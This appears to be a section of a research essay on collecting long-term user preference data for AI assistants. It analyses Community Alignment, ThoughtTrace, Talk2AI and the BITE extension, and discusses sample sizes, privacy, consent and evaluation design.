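If both replies in January had been cheerful 12-month plans, Dana's choice would have shown almost nothing about whether she wanted a plan at all. Bradley and Terry's formula gives a way to measure this. Let w be how much a person cares about some quality and Δ how much two replies differ in it. If they are otherwise equal, the person picks the reply with more of it with probability p = σ(wΔ), and the information that one choice provides about w is

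$$I=\Delta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

This quantity is the Fisher information, which determines how precisely a given number of choices can estimate w. With w = 1, the information from one choice is 0.01 when the replies differ by Δ = 0.2 and 0.20 when they differ by Δ = 1, so one choice between distinct replies provides about as much information as 20 choices between similar ones. If the gap is too wide, the information falls again, reaching 0.09 at Δ = 6, because nearly everyone picks the same reply.

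Language models tend to produce pairs of replies that are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the replies of 21 models. It used two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from secular and rational values to traditional and religious ones, and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning economic and physical security. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright, and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had picked to cover a range of values.

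People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' English replies almost all fell on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of those preferences. That figure may be somewhat low because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose a fourth reply, Llama's default, which was probably the closest to what models normally write.

Drawing more replies from the same model added little variety. On average, 15% of sets of four replies included at least one traditional reply, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented reply. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase the range of values. So the team used what they call *negatively correlated sampling*. They asked a model to write all four replies together and "represent diverse values", which makes each reply less likely to resemble the others. With this method, 60%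 of sets included at least one traditional reply and 53% included at least one survival-oriented reply.

The researchers then tested what a model could learn from each kind of data. They took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o label the reply closer to a given value as preferred, and trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's replies that fitted the value better than the original model's.

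| Value to learn | Replies from one model | Replies from 21 models | One model asked for diverse replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

One model told to vary its replies beat 21 models that weren't. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference when the replies differ, but not whether people would like the trained models. The instruction to vary values also suits a test about values. The Meta team acknowledge that they have shown the benefit only for these two dimensions.

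Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four replies at each of two to four turns, and the typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. They explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same replies. On the first turn, one of the four replies is Llama's default, so some of the labels apply to text close to what a model would actually write.

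For long conversations, a sampler should vary what the assistant does next in its replies as well as the values they express. Dana's January replies, for example, differed in whether the assistant answered or asked a question. A sampler could request one reply that answers, one that asks, one that disagrees and one that suggests waiting.

### What users think but don't type

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) records users' reasons, which most datasets lack. Its 1,058 participants used a chatbot for two everyday tasks of their own choosing, with ten minutes for each. They could attach private notes to any message, giving their reason for sending it or their reaction to the reply. The dataset contains 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations with 20 models.

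Users' notes on their reactions contain a lot that their messages don't. An AI judge rated how well each user's next message covered their reaction to the previous reply, and the average was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). One user asked for help preparing for a trip, got a standard checklist and then asked for a structured breakdown. Their notes show that they were an anxious first-time international traveller who thought the list was generic and didn't account for the conference they were going to. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably guess such reactions, even though they were usually given the user's next message. Their guesses averaged 2.5 for similarity to the real notes.

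Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They found replies that had dissatisfied users, had a model rewrite them, and trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the new versions. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites relied on users' follow-up messages, and to 48.1% when they relied on the private notes. Most of the gain was therefore possible without the notes. In the same conversations, the researchers found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction using the notes and 450 using the messages. Finding more cases is useful in itself, but it means the extra 4.5 points may come from having more examples as much as from having better ones.

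Models also predicted users' next messages better with the notes, scoring 30.6 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 21.6 without them. Participants could write notes at any time, even after the conversation, so some reactions may reflect what the person went on to say. Researchers could check for this using each note's timestamp.

### Coming back for more sessions

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations in spring 2025. Each person talked with one of four models, always on the same topic, which was either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their personality and trust in language models. Afterwards, they reported how far their opinion had moved, how human the model seemed, and how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather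 than give to a related charity.

The study was about persuasion, and participants did not choose between replies. The conversations were also far from natural. Participants had to open with at least 50 words and complete ten exchanges. On-screen cards encouraged them to challenge the assistant, which had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject.

Required answers can also be poor. After every session, participants had to write at least 50 words on what they now thought. The sample answer in the paper is an encyclopaedic account of the causes of climate change, with a heading and bullet points, and looks very much like pasted text. The quality checks were for missing answers and for participants who gave everything the same score, so they wouldn't catch pasted text.

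Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, come closest to recording what happens next. Their browser extension, BITE, works like this:

1. It detects a chatbot conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or job applications, and asks the user to rate the reply.
2. It keeps the user's browsing history on their own computer.
3. When the user opens a Gmail message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, it shows the old reply and asks for a new rating.
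4. It asks whether the user will share their browsing between the two ratings. They can refuse each time.

In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and collected a second rating for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently emailed colleagues a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

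The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but ratings of the other four qualities did not change significantly, and all the ratings came from eight people. No comparison group rated the same replies again without a triggering email, so some of the drop might come from being asked twice. The trial shows that the method can work, but it does not establish how much people's judgements usually change.

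The trigger is rather crude because it requires the email and the chat to share more than half of their combined distinct words. If each has 100 distinct words, at least 67 must match. Few booking confirmations would overlap that much with a chat about where to go on holiday. An email also doesn't prove that the person followed the advice. Asking the person "What did you decide?" two weeks later would miss fewer cases.

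| Requirement | Community Alignment | ThoughtTrace | Talk2AI | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated first | No | Described afterwards | Topic assigned | No |
| Full history | One conversation of 2–4 turns | Two short tasks | Four sessions | Separate conversations |
| Random alternatives | Four varied replies | No | Model assigned at random | No |
| Rejected replies continued | No | No | No | No |
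| Strength or "no preference" | No | Written reactions only | No choices | Ratings only |
| Repeated items | Across people | No | Same surveys weekly | Same reply rated twice |
| Context | Demographics | Demographics, use of AI | Demographics, personality | Topic; browsing if shared |
| Reasons | 44% of choices | Yes | Views on the topic | Optional comments |
| Events between sessions | No | No | No | Matching emails |
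| Later ratings and outcomes | No | No | Opinions, not outcomes | Ratings after about two days |

Each design fills a different part of the list, and together they cover most of it. None of them continues a rejected reply.

### How many people it would take

Changed preferences are the hardest thing to collect, because researchers have to wait for them. The 13-week study by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of the numbers. Large shifts in preference followed 17.5% of the experiences it could use, and it could use 470 of 960 reports. The others concerned plans that hadn't gone ahead or lacked some of the ratings. To observe 1,000 experiences followed by a change, a study would need

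$$\frac{1000}{0.175}\times\frac{960}{470}\approx 11{,}700\ \text{reports}$$

or about 1,950 people who each give six. The 95% interval for the 17.5% runs from 13.2% to 21.9%, which puts the number of people anywhere from 1,550 to 2,600.

Many more people would have to sign up than finish. In *Talk2AI*, 2,644 people registered and 770 (29%) provided complete, usable data for all four weeks. At that rate, the study would need about 6,700 registrations, and it may need more because it lasts 13 weeks.

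A large developer could afford to pay the participants. If each of the 1,950 people spent five hours on the study, their 9,750 hours would cost $273,000 at $28 an hour, the lowest rate for Community Alignment. That is less than Lambert's figure for a smaller contract with a data vendor. Staff, software and payments to people who drop out would add to the cost.

With a thousand changed preferences, researchers could measure a model's accuracy on them to within about three percentage points. But a change tests the model only if it affects something the person later asks for. If a quarter of the changes came up in conversation, researchers would need 7,800 people to get 1,000 useful cases. They could raise that share by suggesting tasks that depend on the changed preference, but the conversations would be less natural.

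The 13-week study's estimate lacks a comparison group. People whose plans fell through could serve as one, which would make part of the unusable half useful.

### Where the requirements conflict

Asking people for reasons changes how they behave. Jin and colleagues warn that participants who expect to explain themselves may take clearer or more extreme positions because those are easier to write down. One of BITE's users began to notice how often the chatbot was affirming and became more critical of it, which made them less like a typical user. Researchers can measure the effect by asking for reasons in a random selection of sessions and comparing people's behavior in those sessions with their behavior in the rest, but they then lose most of the explanations.

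Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that explain a preference also identify the person. In a city of 500,000 adults, if one in 200 is an accountant and one in 1,000 had a baby in June, only two or three people fit both, assuming the two facts are independent. Dana's record also mentions her teaching course, her sister and her partner's job, so removing her name does little to protect her privacy, and her sister and partner never agreed to take part.

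The consent text that Jin and colleagues printed promises participants anonymity and does not mention publication. The released data contain no names or contact details, but they include each person's occupation, age range and country alongside the conversations. The documentation prohibits using the data to identify anyone or build tools for manipulation. However, the licence lets anyone copy and reuse the data, so these limits depend largely on users' goodwill.

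Consent given once at the start isn't enough for a dataset that records months of someone's conversations, because participants can't know in January what they will mention in March. A better procedure would show them each session afterwards, let them remove parts of it, and ask for consent again before any release. The raw text could stay on a controlled server where approved researchers run their analyses, with only short, checked extracts made public. Participants should also know that deleting a record later won't remove it from a model already trained on it.

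BITE lets people decide what to share by asking permission at each event, and three of its eight users wanted more control, such as approving individual web addresses. But people will probably refuse most often when the subject is sensitive, which would skew the shared data towards homework and shopping. Homework already made up 69% of what BITE captured.

Paid samples have selection biases of their own. Community Alignment's recruiters aimed for samples that matched each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. All annotators needed some English, even those who chatted in Hindi or Italian. The team published smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance them by education.

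Balancing can only correct for things somebody thought to measure. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* tested this with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A classifier that saw only the users' messages correctly identified which dataset they came from 78.7% of the time. Matching the conversations by topic, purpose, length and how users followed up lowered its accuracy only to 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%. People who use a chatbot for different reasons write differently in ways the usual categories don't describe.

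Finally, preference labels become less useful as models change. The replies in Community Alignment come from Llama 3.3 70B, and each year developers can learn less from a choice between two of them about how people would judge a current model. Goals, events and reasons stay relevant for longer. Dana's need to keep her salary will matter just as much next year, so storing it separately from her choices would let developers use it to judge replies from newer models. They would still need some new comparisons to check that those judgements match what people choose.

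### Asking users, or writing rules, instead

There is a good case for spending the money elsewhere. Models in HorizonBench did much better once the user stated the new preference, and an assistant that asked Dana in February whether anything had changed might have got such a statement for free. Her answer would also have been up to date, specific to her, and stored only in her own history. The assistant can learn only what is likely from a dataset of other people's changes.

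Written principles take even less work. A developer could tell the model to check an old preference after a major life event, to ask before giving advice that is hard to reverse, and to treat its own notes as guesses. A few such sentences would address much of what went wrong in the Dana examples, and anyone could read them and object, which nobody can do with a million preference labels.

These approaches still depend on evidence about people. Asking isn't enough if the model fails to act on the answer, as GPT-6 Astra often did. An assistant also has to know when a question is worth the interruption, and a rule such as "ask when it matters" doesn't specify when that is. Somebody also has to decide whether a reply follows a given principle, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their doubts about human judgements apply to constitutional AI too. People asked directly may also make up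 an answer on the spot, as annotators do.

It seems sensible to improve the questions and the rules first, and to build the dataset mainly to test them. About 2,000 people would provide little training data by a large developer's standards, but more than enough to find out whether a new rule about clarifying questions leaves users better off a month later.

### How to judge the dataset

A dataset of this kind needs harder tests than the usual one of predicting held-back choices.

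1. **New people and later sessions.** The test should include people who are absent from the training data, and also the later sessions of people whose earlier ones are present. Splitting the data at random would let a model see Dana's April session while it predicts her choice in February.
2. **A realistic ceiling.** If people repeat their own choice 80% of the time when they see a pair again, even a perfect model can't predict more than about 89% of single choices. This follows from solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, where q is the chance that someone gives their more usual answer. A model at 85% would then be nearly as good as possible.
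3. **Preferences that changed.** Researchers should report accuracy before and after recorded events, along with how often the model falls back on the old preference. They should also check that it doesn't invent changes for people whose preferences stayed the same.
4. **Rejected replies.** A useful reward model should predict which replies led to better later ratings, including those that users turned down at first.
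5. **Other datasets and newer models.** *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* found that the measured quality of a simulated user depended on which dataset supplied the test, and that the gaps between assistants depended on which dataset had trained the simulated user. Good results on one's own data are therefore weak evidence. The test should include conversations that another team collected in another way, with replies from models released since.

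The most convincing test would be a trial with real users. Developers would train one assistant on the new dataset and another on ordinary comparisons that cost the same amount to collect, then randomly assign new users to one of the two for two or three months. They would compare later ratings and outcomes, how often each assistant asked a question, and how many people stopped using each one. If the assistant trained on ordinary comparisons did just as well, the extra surveys and the loss of privacy would be hard to justify.
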